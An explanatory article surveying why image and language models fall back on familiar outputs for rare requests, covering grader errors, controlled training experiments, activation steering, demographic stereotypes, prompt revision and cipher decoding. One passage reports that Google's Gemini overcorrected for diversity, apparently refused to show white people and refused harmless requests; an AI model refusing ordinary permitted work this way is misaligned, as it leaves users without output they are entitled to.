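Alzahrani and colleagues ran the main test with the models' reasoning switched off. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by 3.8 points when they switched it on for four of the models, and by 4.3 points when they warned all 16 that some pictures were digitally altered. Bigger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family, but the best of the 16 reached only 64.6%.

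Their pictures came from Google's image model Nano Banana, which first made the ordinary version and then edited it. People checked every pair and had the model redo the bad ones, so the pictures don't show how often Nano Banana succeeds. With editing and repeated attempts, though, the model could draw hundreds of objects that other models then misread.

The direction of an automatic grader's error depends on the question it is asked. A grader asked to count the ears will tend to report two, whether the generator drew two or four, so it will catch the failures but also reject many of the successes. Suppose one generator gets the number right in 80 pictures out of 100 and another in 40. A grader that counts correctly in half of the altered pictures would pass about 40 and 20, which halves the difference between the generators. If the request was to remove a part, the grader would pass at most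 about a third of the correct pictures. In preference training like Rapidata's, where GPT-4o judged pictures of wine glasses, such a grader would often fail to reward correct pictures.

A leading question can cause the opposite error. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions because vision-language models tend to answer yes. A grader asked whether a picture shows a rabbit with four ears may therefore accept a rabbit with two. Cazzaniga avoided this problem with the clocks by not telling the readers which times the prompts had specified, but readers who don't know the request can still be biased toward the usual answer.

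It is unclear how much this affects the RareBench results, since most of those prompts concern textures, shapes and actions rather than numbers of parts. GPT-4o and people gave similar scores to the pictures made with Rare-to-Frequent, 75.7 and 73.7. But GPT-4o gave plain Stable Diffusion 61.5 and people gave it 67.0, possibly because GPT-4o classed a slightly hairy frog as an ordinary frog and gave no credit for the hair. Rare-to-Frequent's gain over the plain model was larger in GPT-4o's scores than in people's, mostly because GPT-4o scored the plain model lower.

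Anyone who uses an automatic grader for unusual pictures should first test it on pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, because accuracy on the ordinary ones is a poor guide to accuracy on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score of the 16 models on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Cropping the picture to the part in question may help, since removing the background did. For missing parts, asking people is safer, and they needed only a few seconds per picture in Alzahrani's study.

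## Experiments that control how rare a concept is

Most of the failures described so far are consistent with people seldom having photographed the requested thing, but none of them proves that this is the cause. The companies behind the leading image generators don't publish their training pictures, so outsiders can't count how often a full wine glass or a clock at 2:35 appears in them. Commercial models also differ in other ways, including their captions, size, text processing, further training and whether other software rewrites the prompt. Any of these could explain why one model succeeds where another fails.

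Researchers can count how often a concept appears in a public training set, but the counts can be misleading. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, found that Stable Diffusion 3 is better at drawing the numbers of objects that captions in LAION-2B mention more often. But nine apples would be harder to draw than two even if both were equally common. To separate these factors, researchers train small models from scratch on pictures they made themselves, changing one property of the data at a time.

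### Two colored shapes

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used pictures of two overlapping shapes on a black background, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". Each shape was a circle, triangle or square in red, green or blue, and the two shapes in a picture always had different colors. This gives 54 combinations, and a program drew 1,000 pictures of each. The diffusion models were tiny, with 3.7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each version of the data, the team trained four models from different random starting points. They used automatic classifiers to check 100 generated pictures per test.

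They compared ordinary prompting with activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the values a model computes while making a picture. They found the vector in four steps:

1. Collect pictures that show the target combination.
2. Add noise to them and have the model estimate that noise, given a starting prompt.
3. Adjust the vector, and nothing else, to reduce the model's error.
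4. Add the finished vector whenever the model generates a picture.

The team steered the model by adding vectors either to its representation of the prompt or to the network's narrow middle layer. This left the model's parameters unchanged, so if steering worked where prompting failed, the model could probably already draw the target. Steering through the prompt representation was more reliable. With balanced training data, it matched prompting, and both were more than 90% accurate.

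The team then removed every picture of one combination, such as a green triangle behind a blue square, and the model still produced it reliably when prompted. This was presumably because the other 53 combinations showed the same colors and shapes in many different pairings. Ni and colleagues define a rare concept as one whose probability in the training data is near zero, and they attribute failures like the thorny dolphin to that rarity. In this experiment the probability was exactly zero, so a missing combination is not enough to cause a failure, at least with material this simple.

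### Three ways to damage the data

To make a concept rare, the team cut the number of pictures that showed, for example, a red shape at the back. These pictures normally made up a third of the data, or 18,000 pictures. As their share shrank, accuracy on the target, a red triangle behind a green square, declined slowly until the share reached about 1%, then fell sharply. At that point roughly 540 of these pictures remained, and if the cuts were even, only about 30 of them showed the exact target.

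Below that threshold, steering often worked better than prompting. When no training picture had a square in front, prompts failed to produce one there, but steering succeeded more than half the time. The model had seen squares only at the back, partly hidden, so it had to transfer the shape to a new position. In other cases of this kind, neither method worked well. When a concept is extremely rare in the training data, a model can be unable to draw it, or able to draw it but not from a prompt, and steering helps to distinguish these two cases.

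The second experiment kept the same pictures but removed details from the captions. When no caption gave the color of the back shape, a model prompted for a red triangle behind a green square produced the correct shapes and made the square green, but it got the triangle's color right only about as often as chance. When captions specified fewer than two of the four details, average accuracy fell below 30%. Steering worked slightly better than prompting.

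In this case the model could draw the target, since it sometimes did so by chance, but it had no way to do so on request. A user's best option would be to generate several pictures and pick one. The detail missing from the captions came out at random because the training pictures were still balanced, so the model learned no default. If most of the back shapes had been blue, a model trained on the same captions would have drawn them blue by default.

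In the third experiment, two features always occurred together. Every blue shape at the back was a circle, and every circle at the back was blue. Steering could separate the two features moderately well, producing a blue square or a red circle at the back, for example, but prompting could not. The models therefore had some ability to draw these pictures that prompting did not elicit.

When the team added pictures of other blue shapes at the back, prompts for such shapes soon worked much better. Results for circles in other colors also tended to improve, although the added pictures contained none. The researchers suggest that the models learned what "circle" meant partly from examples of other shapes.

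This experiment is the closest to the wine glass case. Alex O'Connor's example of a horse in a swimming pool is like the single missing combination, because horses and pools each appear in many other settings. A wine glass and a moderate pour are more like the blue circle, since photographs seldom show one without the other. On this account, the rarity of full glasses matters less than how rarely wine glasses appear without their usual contents.

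### How much steering can prove

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) makes a general case for this kind of test. A hand-written prompt can prove that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, since another prompt might work. The paper therefore recommends soft prompts, which replace words with lists of numbers found by an optimizer. Steering a prompt's representation is nearly the same as using a soft prompt.

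Successful steering is slightly ambiguous evidence that a model already had an ability. The optimizer needs pictures of the target, and the vector for the colored shapes contained about 5,000 numbers, so the vector could also carry some information about the target. The clock diagrams that helped image models raised a similar doubt. Failed steering is even weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because the optimizer may have had too few pictures or stopped too soon.

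### Beakers, walkers and gray rainbows

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also tried steering on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with one example for each kind of damage. For each example, they used 200 pictures of the target to find a steering vector, then compared 50 pictures made with and without it.

The example of scarcity was a beaker, which the model often failed to draw although it is a simple object. About 52,000 captions in LAION-2B contain the word. With steering, pictures that had shown something unrelated showed transparent cylinders with measurement marks and liquid inside, while pictures that already showed a beaker barely changed.

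The test for captions that omit details used the prompt "a person walking left". The word "walking" appears in over 3.45 million captions, but "walking left" appears in only 431 and "walking right" in 585. The model can draw people facing either way, but the prompt doesn't reliably control which way they face. Steering often made no difference, and it sometimes turned people to the right, although nobody in the 200 example pictures faced that way. Steering also worked poorly with colored shapes when captions had left out a detail. But the optimizer ran for only 13 steps here, compared with 5,000 for the shapes, so a longer run might have worked better.

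A black-and-white rainbow was the example of features that always occur together. Stable Diffusion can make black-and-white pictures of other things, but it kept coloring the rainbow. With steering, some pictures showed a gray arc, some had no rainbow, some looked like wood grain and others stayed in color.

The team gives no success rates for these examples and had no control over the training data, so the proposed cause of each failure is a hypothesis. A model could fail to produce a gray rainbow because gray rainbows are scarce, because captions seldom mention a rainbow's colors, or because rainbows and color are linked. These problems usually occur together in photographs.

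### Abilities that appear before prompts can elicit them

The steering experiments tested finished models, but an earlier study, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024), tested models during training to find out when they gained an ability. (This is not the Park who led *Rare-to-Frequent*.) The team trained small diffusion models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 pictures of each, and withheld small blue circles. They requested pictures by giving the models numbers for color and size instead of words.

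At intervals during training, the team asked for the withheld small blue circle in three ways:

- An ordinary request used the same values for "blue" and "small" as the training data.
- Overprompting asked for a more intense blue than any in training. If blue had been (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in amounts of red, green and blue, the request might be (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).
- A latent intervention changed the request's internal representation by adding some of the direction for "blue" and subtracting some of the direction for "large".

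With ordinary requests, some of the five training runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, while others never succeeded. Overprompting and the latent intervention worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps onward. Between about 6,000 and 8,000 steps, the models could make small blue circles, but ordinary requests did not produce them. None of these methods worked before about 6,000 steps, and guidance also helped only after that point.

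Park and colleagues tried several strengths of each special method and reported the best result, which gave these methods more chances than the ordinary request. This may exaggerate their accuracy, but it doesn't explain why both methods began to work at about the same time. In some runs, the ordinary request also worked earlier when the team took an earlier version of the model and replaced the part that processes requests with the same part from the end of training. The delay in those runs came from learning to link the request to an ability the model already had.

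Early in training, when asked for the small blue circle, the models tended to produce one of the familiar circles, whichever matched the more visible property. If the colors differed strongly and the sizes only a little, they produced a large blue circle. The models also learned a property sooner when it made a bigger difference to the pixels. This could matter for clocks, though nobody seems to have tested it. Moving two thin hands changes very little of a picture, so learning their positions reduces a model's error less than learning the color of the dial.

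### The yellow strawberry

A second experiment in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* studies captions that omit obvious details. People rarely write "red strawberry", and the paper shows an image model producing a red strawberry when prompted for a "yellow strawberry". To imitate this, the team trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, but hid the word "red" in some of the triangle captions. Finally, they asked the models for a blue triangle, which was not in the training data.

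With no captions altered, the triangle came out blue. It turned purple as the share of captions without "red" rose, and came out red when no caption mentioned the color. The pictures stayed the same, so the captions caused the change. All the triangles in this training set were red, so the model came to associate "triangle" with that color. This explains why these triangles turned red while the colored shapes with missing captions came out in random colors.

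The purple triangle is the clearest controlled example of a prompt that has some influence but not enough. When half the captions omitted the color, ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 training steps. Asking for a more intense blue gave 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps. Users who asked for wine pouring over the edge of the glass were trying a similar remedy in words.

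Park and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs of faces. After 2 million training steps, a model that had never seen a woman in a hat still did not draw one from an ordinary request, but a latent intervention could make it do so. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2025), by some of the same researchers, continued the work on how models learn to combine concepts. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues later trained models on 16,000 pictures of men's and women's faces, with and without hats. Accuracy again dropped sharply when hats appeared in less than about 1% of the pictures.

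### Unfamiliar words

A prompt can also contain nothing that the model has learned to depict. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested such prompts on the commercial generator Midjourney. They wrote 130 prompts from invented names, misspelled words, web addresses, abbreviations, strings known to confuse language models, and words in Finnish and Tagalog, choosing terms that were absent or uncommon in a searchable index of 5.8 billion captioned pictures. They identified ten recurring pictures among the 520 results, which they call default images. One, a portrait of a woman with a bird on her head, appeared for many unrelated prompts.

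They then looked for the same pattern in 757,728 pictures that Midjourney users had made from short prompts between 2022 and 2025. Software grouped pictures that looked alike and discarded groups whose prompts shared words or had similar meanings. This left 4,715 groups, containing just under 5% of the pictures. The sample excluded prompts of more than 25 characters, so that share does not estimate how common default images are on Midjourney. Some groups may also contain reasonable responses to different vague prompts, since a picture of a person on a long road could illustrate many abstract ideas.

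Adding recognizable words to a prompt usually replaced the default image with something relevant, whereas in the half-full wine glass case, the familiar words "wine glass" bring in the unwanted version. The things requested need not be rare in pictures. The Tagalog words for child, dog and fire all led to default images, though Midjourney can draw a dog. Translating the words would let Midjourney draw these things, so the missing link is between the word and the picture.

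The failure can be hard to notice. Simonen and colleagues took a prompt for a woman with a raven on her head and replaced "raven" with an invented word. 48 participants saw the resulting picture beside the original prompt and rated their satisfaction at 4.9 out of 7 on average. A picture made from a wholly unfamiliar prompt scored 2.4. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the model's behavior from other things the platform does, such as rewriting prompts, so their study documents the pattern but can't establish its cause the way the experiments with shapes can.

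### From toy data to large models

The 1% threshold cannot apply directly to large models. Stable Diffusion draws people walking, yet only 3.45 million of LAION-2B's roughly two billion captions contain "walking", which is less than 0.2%. Converting the threshold to a fixed number of pictures does not work either. About 540 pictures were enough for a red shape at the back, while Stable Diffusion did poorly on beakers despite 52,000 captions. Some of those captions may accompany pictures without a beaker, and a beaker has more parts to learn than a red shape. The experiment does show that accuracy can collapse suddenly as examples become scarce, but nobody can yet predict where this will happen in a commercial model.

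Jeong and colleagues found that rarity matters less than the difficulty of the scene. They trained models on up to 100,000 computer-generated scenes of spheres and cubes, with concepts either equally common or skewed as in LAION-2B. The models received requests as category labels, so problems with language could not affect the results. They got colors and positions right more than 90% of the time, even with the skewed data. When asked for up to ten objects, models trained on 10,000 or 50,000 pictures failed to produce the right number, but models trained on 100,000 could, largely regardless of the skew. Counting improved greatly when the objects in the training pictures were arranged in a regular pattern.

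This doesn't necessarily contradict the threshold, because a skewed data set may still contain enough examples of its rarest concept. But it shows that the correlation between counting accuracy and captions in LAION-2B is poor evidence that rarity causes counting errors.

Results differed for combinations of properties. The team paired ten values of one property with ten of another and withheld between 10 and 80 of the 100 pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell as the team withheld more, though it held up best for colors and worst for spatial relations. In a more realistic version with everyday objects, models asked for two objects that had never appeared together often drew only one. This extends the result with colored shapes, where prompting still worked when one of 54 combinations was missing. Models seem to need to see many different pairings before they can produce the rest, and real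 pictures cover only a small fraction of those possible.

*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) puts more weight on frequency, reporting that once a model and its training set are large enough, the distribution of the data becomes the main influence on how well the model combines concepts. It also proposes a change to training that compensates for uneven data. The disagreement may come from differences in scale, since small models have trouble with complicated scenes that large ones handle easily. Settling it would require training several large models on datasets that differ only in how often a few chosen concepts appear, which is expensive.

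Testing existing large models for hidden abilities takes less computation. Kang and colleagues noticed that Stable Diffusion 3.0 could draw "a child riding a swing" but struggled with "a carrot riding a swing". They spread out the words' internal representations by a factor of 1.3 and made a further adjustment toward the meaning of the whole prompt. This raised the model's average score on RareBench from 61.5 to 78.4 when GPT-4o judged the images, and from 53.5 to 78.0 when people did.

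Unlike steering, this method needs no pictures of the target. Any information about the carrot must come from the prompt and the model, so the method's success is better evidence that the model already had the ability. But the method also improved results on ordinary requests. On a standard test of common objects, the share of pictures with the objects in the right positions rose from 34% to 50%, and the share with the right attributes on each object rose from 36% to 61%. Part of the apparent effect of rarity may therefore come from a general weakness in how these models use text, which is easier to see when the user requests something other than the model's default.

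## Scenes of people that photographs seldom show

Requests about people can fail in the same ways as requests about objects. The best-known example comes from global health, where the usual photograph shows a white doctor helping African children. In 2023 the social scientist Arsenii Alenichev, the sociologist Patricia Kingori and the anthropologist Koen Peeters Grietens tried to reverse this image by asking Midjourney for Black African doctors treating white children. *The Lancet Global Health* published their commentary on the results that August.

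### Black doctors and white children

The team used Midjourney 5.1. Oxford's Ethox Centre quotes one prompt, "Black African doctor is helping poor and sick White children, photojournalism", which produced a white doctor with Black children. The team then specified that the doctors were providing food, vaccines or medicine. According to the NPR story *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (Michigan Public, 2023), the children were still almost always Black, and Alenichev estimated that the doctors were white in 22 of more than 350 images. Yet Midjourney produced what was requested when the prompt asked only for Black African doctors or only for white suffering children.

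Requests for traditional African healers helping white children produced 152 images. Twenty-five showed white men in beads and boldly printed clothes. One showed a Black healer holding a white child's hands, the only image in the experiment of a Black person caring for a white person. *Perpetuating Prejudice*, from Peeters Grietens's Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, reports that the patients had dark skin in all of more than 300 attempts, presumably leaving out this exception.

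Alenichev told NPR that this was not a rigorous study, but the result is so lopsided that statistical care matters less than careful interpretation. White doctors appeared in only about 6% of the images, although people usually describe the result as the model reproducing the "white savior" picture. In the other images the doctors were presumably Black, as requested, but the children were Black too. The most common error was therefore to give everyone the same race.

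The tradition of white saviors in photographs can't fully explain that error, since it would favor white doctors. The word "African" may have set the scene in Africa, where most children are Black, or the model may have applied "Black" to the children as well as the doctors. Asking for a Black doctor vaccinating a white child in Manchester would help separate these explanations. The model could put two races in one picture, since it did so whenever it made the doctor white.

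### The photographs behind the pictures

A follow-up paper, *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024), traces such pictures to a long history of Western images of Africa. Humanitarian organizations and their colonial predecessors showed suffering African children and outsiders helping them, while films and tourist advertising showed savannah and wildlife. This would explain why the prompt "doctors help children in Africa" sometimes produced scenes with elephants and giraffes. People make the same mistake. In 2014, Delta Air Lines used a giraffe to represent Ghana, which has no giraffes.

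Researchers writing in Medical Xpress (2023) describe their study of pictures in publications about vaccination and antibiotic resistance. They found that the images chosen gave women and children of color in low-income countries less dignity than people in high-income countries, and that the publications often used pictures out of context. This supports the account of the tradition, but it does not show how often a Black doctor appears with a white child in Midjourney's training data.

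Alenichev and colleagues doubt that adjusting datasets and algorithms will solve the problem for long, and they want investment in local photojournalism instead. New photographs would help if scarcity is the cause, though they would take years to accumulate. The Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua got around a similar failure more quickly. When he asked Midjourney for an "elegant African man on the runway", it produced people who looked poor and ragged. He then supplied about 40 pictures, some of them edited, including photographs of his parents and of fashion shows, and Midjourney produced the stylish older Africans he wanted. As with the clock diagrams, the reference images supplied part of the answer, but the results show that the model could make such pictures.

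### An Asian man and a white woman

In April 2024 Mia Sato, a reporter at The Verge, had a similar problem with Meta's image generator. PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Is Horrible at Generating Mixed-Race Couples* (2024) quotes several of her prompts, including "Asian man and Caucasian friend" and "Asian man and white wife". In dozens of attempts, the generator kept returning two Asian people. It got the races right only once, for an Asian woman with a Caucasian husband, and VentureBeat reports that it made the husband noticeably older than his wife. PetaPixel repeated the request for an Asian man with a white wife and also got Asian couples.

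Other pairings suggest that the problem extended beyond one kind of couple. RetailWire reports that a request for an Asian woman with a Caucasian friend produced two Asian women, and a request for a Black woman with an Asian friend produced two Black women. Both women were of the race mentioned first, as mostly happened with "Black African" in the doctor test. An easy check would be to reverse the order of the words. If the result changed, part of the cause would be how the model attaches adjectives to people, a weakness that also affects pictures of objects.

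The generator could draw some mixed couples. A request for a Black Jewish man and his Asian wife produced a Black man in a yarmulke with an Asian woman. By April 10, about a week after Sato's report, NextShark's *Meta’s AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together* found that the original pairing sometimes worked, though certain prompts still failed. The world's supply of photographs can't have changed much in a week, so if Meta did fix something, it was probably something else. But the generator had succeeded occasionally before, so the later successes may have been luck.

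These scenes are ordinary in life, unlike the wine glass filled to the brim. Black doctors treat white children every day, and mixed couples are common in many countries. The scenes are more like the clock at 2:35, which is also rare mainly in pictures.

Unlike a wrong picture of a clock, a wrong picture of people can harm those it leaves out or misrepresents. A mixed couple who can't get a picture of a couple like themselves are excluded from something that works for others. Health organizations also use generated images in public campaigns. The World Health Organization confirmed that it had used Midjourney to make an image of a Black child in dirty clothes with the words "When you smoke, I starve". According to DESIblitz, AI-generated pictures of extreme poverty have since become more common on stock photo sites, and major health charities use them. If such pictures enter later training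 sets, they will make the familiar scenes even more common.

### Stereotyped defaults and refused requests

The global health team also asked for an "HIV patient receiving care", and 148 of the 150 patients were Black. The prompt doesn't mention race, so this result is a default rather than a failure to follow the request. Most people with HIV live in Africa, but that can't justify a share of nearly 99%. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* reports a similar default. Four image models showed mostly light-skinned men in nearly all roles in anesthesia, pain medicine and intensive care, especially senior ones. Such defaults can be unfair even if the model would follow a more specific request.

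*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) gave examples of stereotypes that persisted even when prompts asked for the opposite. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two problems together, using three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes. One prompt left an attribute open, as in "a mover helping with relocation", one added the stereotypical attribute (a man), and one added its opposite (a woman). The stereotypes came from two collections that people had written to test language models.

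Dai and colleagues made three pictures per prompt with Qwen-Image, an open model from 2025, and repeated the test on the older Stable Diffusion 3. A vision-language model then judged which attribute each picture showed, if either, without seeing the prompt. The table groups the scenes by how many of the three neutral pictures showed the stereotype:

| Model and neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Stereotype requested and shown | Opposite requested and shown | Opposite requested, stereotype shown |
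|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, none | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-Image, one or two | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-Image, all three | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, none | 26.7% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, one or two | 76.5% | 37.2% | 22.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, all three | 96.4% | 37.8% | 47.6% |

The rise in the second column is unsurprising, because a model that draws a man by default will also draw one on request. The last column is more informative. In scenes where Qwen-Image always showed the stereotype by default, it still did so in 31% of pictures when the prompt asked for the opposite. The request therefore removed the stereotype from more than two thirds of the pictures, which fits a prior that partly outweighs the prompt. But some requests had no effect, such as "a woman mover helping with relocation", for which every sampled picture showed a man.

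Qwen-Image showed the requested opposite in about 53% of its pictures, and Stable Diffusion 3 in about 37%, whether the default was moderate or strong. With a strong default, the failures were more likely to show the stereotype instead of neither attribute. The figures were low for scenes without a default, probably because those scenes involved attributes that are hard to show in a picture, such as nationality.

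These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because Dai and colleagues chose the 1,831 scenes from 4,705 for the stereotyped lean of Qwen-Image's neutral pictures. Many of the contrasts, such as a smart chess player and a dumb one, don't involve race or gender. But the pattern held in new pictures of 300 of the scenes, so it wasn't an accident of the pictures used for selection. In the new pictures, 32% of requests for the opposite still gave the stereotype when the default was strong. When GPT-5.4 judged the original pictures, the figure was 23%.

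The automatic judges also show stereotyping. In a separate rating task, people rated a picture of a woman in an office with hunting trophies 0.42 on a stereotyping scale from 0 to 5, while two vision-language models rated it 4, apparently because they classed the trophies as masculine. Automatic graders similarly tend to report the usual number of legs on an animal.

Dai and colleagues tested newer commercial models only on the neutral prompts. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had the most stereotyped defaults of the four models they compared, averaging 3.49 out of 5, although 99.6% of its pictures matched the prompt. Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16 but returned no picture for 21% of the requests, mostly about race, religion and professions. Failures on explicit requests persisted in an open model from 2025, but these results don't show whether the best commercial models share them, because a model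 with a strong default may still follow explicit instructions perfectly, as the clock tests showed.

### Prompts that change on the way

The fault may also lie outside the image model. In many commercial systems, a language model expands or translates the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Users typically can't turn this step off, and only developers who use the programming interface can see the revised prompt, if anyone can. The company xAI stopped providing its revised prompts in about March 2026.

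Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, studied prompt revision in DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. They wrote 280 short prompts about everyday subjects, then made versions that each named a country or region and were written in a language spoken there. With 15 languages and 31 combinations of language and place, this came to 8,960 prompts.

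For "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL-E 3's revised prompt added the Sydney Opera House behind the politician and a koala in the foreground. GPT-Image-1.5 placed "a lawyer in Finland" in front of snow-dusted buildings. An image model that then drew a koala or snow would be following its instructions.

To compare countries, Urman and colleagues converted the revised prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculated

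markedness = 1 − cos(revised "a lawyer", revised "a lawyer in Finland")

Here cos measures how similar the two lists are and equals 1 if they point in the same direction. Averaged over all subjects, the United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, so naming it changed the revised prompt least. Finland reached 0.47. Naming a country ought to change the picture, so a high score is not a fault in itself. The scores also mix the effects of the place and the language.

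The clearer problem is that the same few details appeared whatever the subject. For Swiss and Nordic settings, 77% to 96% of the revised prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive added words, such as "snow" or "chalet". Those for Egypt featured pyramids, and those for Mexico featured sombreros and mariachi.

The image model might have added such details by itself, so Urman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They took English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and GPT-Image-1.5's revisions of them. They gave both versions, with the same settings, to two open image models that don't revise prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. A vision-language model then described the pictures.

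Revised prompts produced more stereotyped pictures. Words such as "kangaroo" and "outback" for Australia, or "pub" and "cobblestone" for the United Kingdom, were distinctive only in descriptions of pictures from revised prompts. India was a partial exception. The models added bindis and curry even without revision, and revision added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. A further test on Switzerland separated translation from revision and showed that revision had an effect of its own.

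The controlled test is good evidence that revision can cause stereotypes, since nothing else differed between the two sets of pictures. It is weaker evidence about how much of the stereotyping in the commercial systems comes from revision, because the team could not give those systems' image models the original prompts. The revisions in the test also came from one small language model, GPT-5.4 nano.

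The study is about details that users did not specify, but revising prompts could also affect explicit requests. If a language model turned "Asian man and white wife" into a description of an Asian wedding, even a perfect image model would draw the wrong couple. There is no evidence that this happened to Sato, who used the generator through Instagram. To rule it out, a tester would need to see the text that the image model received.

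### When developers overcorrect

Prompt revision can also counter stereotypes. For the prompt "a family", DALL-E 3 wrote a description of a picnic with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father and three children, one Black, one South Asian and one Middle Eastern. This is a little improbable but harmless as a default. The same approach causes problems when the request already implies what the people look like.

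In February 2024, about three weeks after Google's Gemini assistant began making pictures of people, it was giving users pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers and apparently refusing to show white people, according to Gizmodo (2024). In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) apologized and announced that the company had paused image generation of people.

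Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes Raghavan as saying that Google had tried to make Gemini show a range of people but had not allowed for "cases that should clearly not show a range". He also said Gemini had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. The prompt for a German soldier in the Second World War doesn't state a race, but most choices would be historically wrong. If an explicit request for a white person also failed, that was an override failure, in which the developer's correction, rather than the training pictures, outweighed the prompt.

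Errors like Gemini's can also occur without any attempt at diversity. Alenichev, Kingori and Peeters Grietens asked Midjourney 100 times for a "British slave trader" and got Black people in 96 of the pictures, as they report in Africa Is Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024). For "British slave owner" it was 81 out of 100. The word "slave" is associated with pictures of Black people, and the model may have applied that association to the trader, much as it gave the African doctors Black patients. We can't tell from the pictures alone whether this association or an attempt at diversity produced them.

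The cause of errors in medical pictures is just as unclear. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* reports that Adobe's and Meta's generators showed both men and women with prostate cancer and with premenstrual syndrome. These errors could come from another misapplied correction, but the researchers mainly suspect the training data, and the same generators showed too many white patients overall.

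Corrections seem to work better when they target a particular stereotype. Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite neutral prompts to make Qwen-Image's pictures less stereotypical. They scored the pictures from 0 to 100, with higher scores for less stereotyped pictures and no credit for pictures that didn't match the original prompt. The unmodified prompts scored 27.4. A general instruction to avoid stereotypes gave 26.6, whereas naming the relevant stereotype and its opposite gave 36.0. The score was 30.3 when software had to look up the stereotype in a database, where it found the right entry for only 40% of prompts. When a different judge was used on a sample of the pictures, naming the stereotype still reduced it, but the combined score didn't improve significantly.

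In the mover example, the language model followed the general instruction by describing a professional mover in work attire, which left the gender to Qwen-Image's default. When it was given the specific stereotype, it added "regardless of gender".

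## Unlikely answers and unusual forms in text

The failures so far have all involved pictures, but language models can also return the familiar version of something when a prompt asks for a different one. They learn mostly by predicting the next token in huge amounts of human writing, so their prior favors text that people often write. The effect is easier to study in text than in pictures because many requests have exactly one correct answer, and researchers can search large collections of web text to estimate how common that answer is.

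### Decoding a cipher

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for the influence of the prior in tasks where probability shouldn't matter. One used the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!"

To decode it, a reader replaces each letter with the one 13 places before it in the alphabet, going from A back to Z. F becomes S, G becomes T, N becomes A and L becomes Y, which gives "Stay". In the second word, U becomes H, R becomes E and E becomes R, which gives "here".

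This procedure works equally well for any message. To test whether GPT-4 also decoded different messages equally well, the team prepared three sets of sentences. The first came from a news site and included "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, software replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The third had the same words as the second in scrambled order. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences correctly but only 13% of the scrambled ones.

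GPT-4's mistakes tended to make the text more ordinary. In a further test, the team replaced one word in each news sentence with one that was grammatical but odd. When GPT-4 decoded these sentences, it changed a bridge of their "owl" to one of their "own", "otters" to "others", and a "beige responsibility" to a big one. Overall, it produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

The probability rule explains how this can happen. Only one message fits a given piece of code, so the prior would make no difference to a model that had fully mastered the cipher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "own" is 100,000 times as likely as "owl" at the end of that sentence. In code, the two words differ by one letter ("bja" and "bjy"). If the model allows a 1-in-1,000 chance of misreading that letter, "own" is still 100 times as likely as "owl" after decoding. If it allows only a 1-in-10-million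 chance, "owl" is 100 times as likely as "own". Even a very strong prior therefore does little harm if the model is good enough at the task.

McCoy and colleagues also tried all 25 possible shifts on the news sentences. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about 50% with a shift of 13, but under 3% with every other shift, including 2. Those three are the most common shifts in web text. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and forums use 13. Difficulty can't explain the pattern, because counting back two places is no harder than counting back three. Frequency explains it imperfectly, since GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3 than with 13, which was by far the most common shift in the web text they searched.

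A rare shift causes errors for a different reason than an odd message does. The model has been trained on few examples of the shift, so it has learned little about how the code relates to the message, and its prior determines most of the answer. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Its answers for that shift were on average 68 single-character changes away from the correct ones, compared with about three for a shift of 13. Similarly, Midjourney produced default images when a prompt contained only unfamiliar words.

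Other simple tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 could join the first letters of the words in a list 76% of the time, but the second letters only 3% of the time. It was right 33% of the time when asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but never when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

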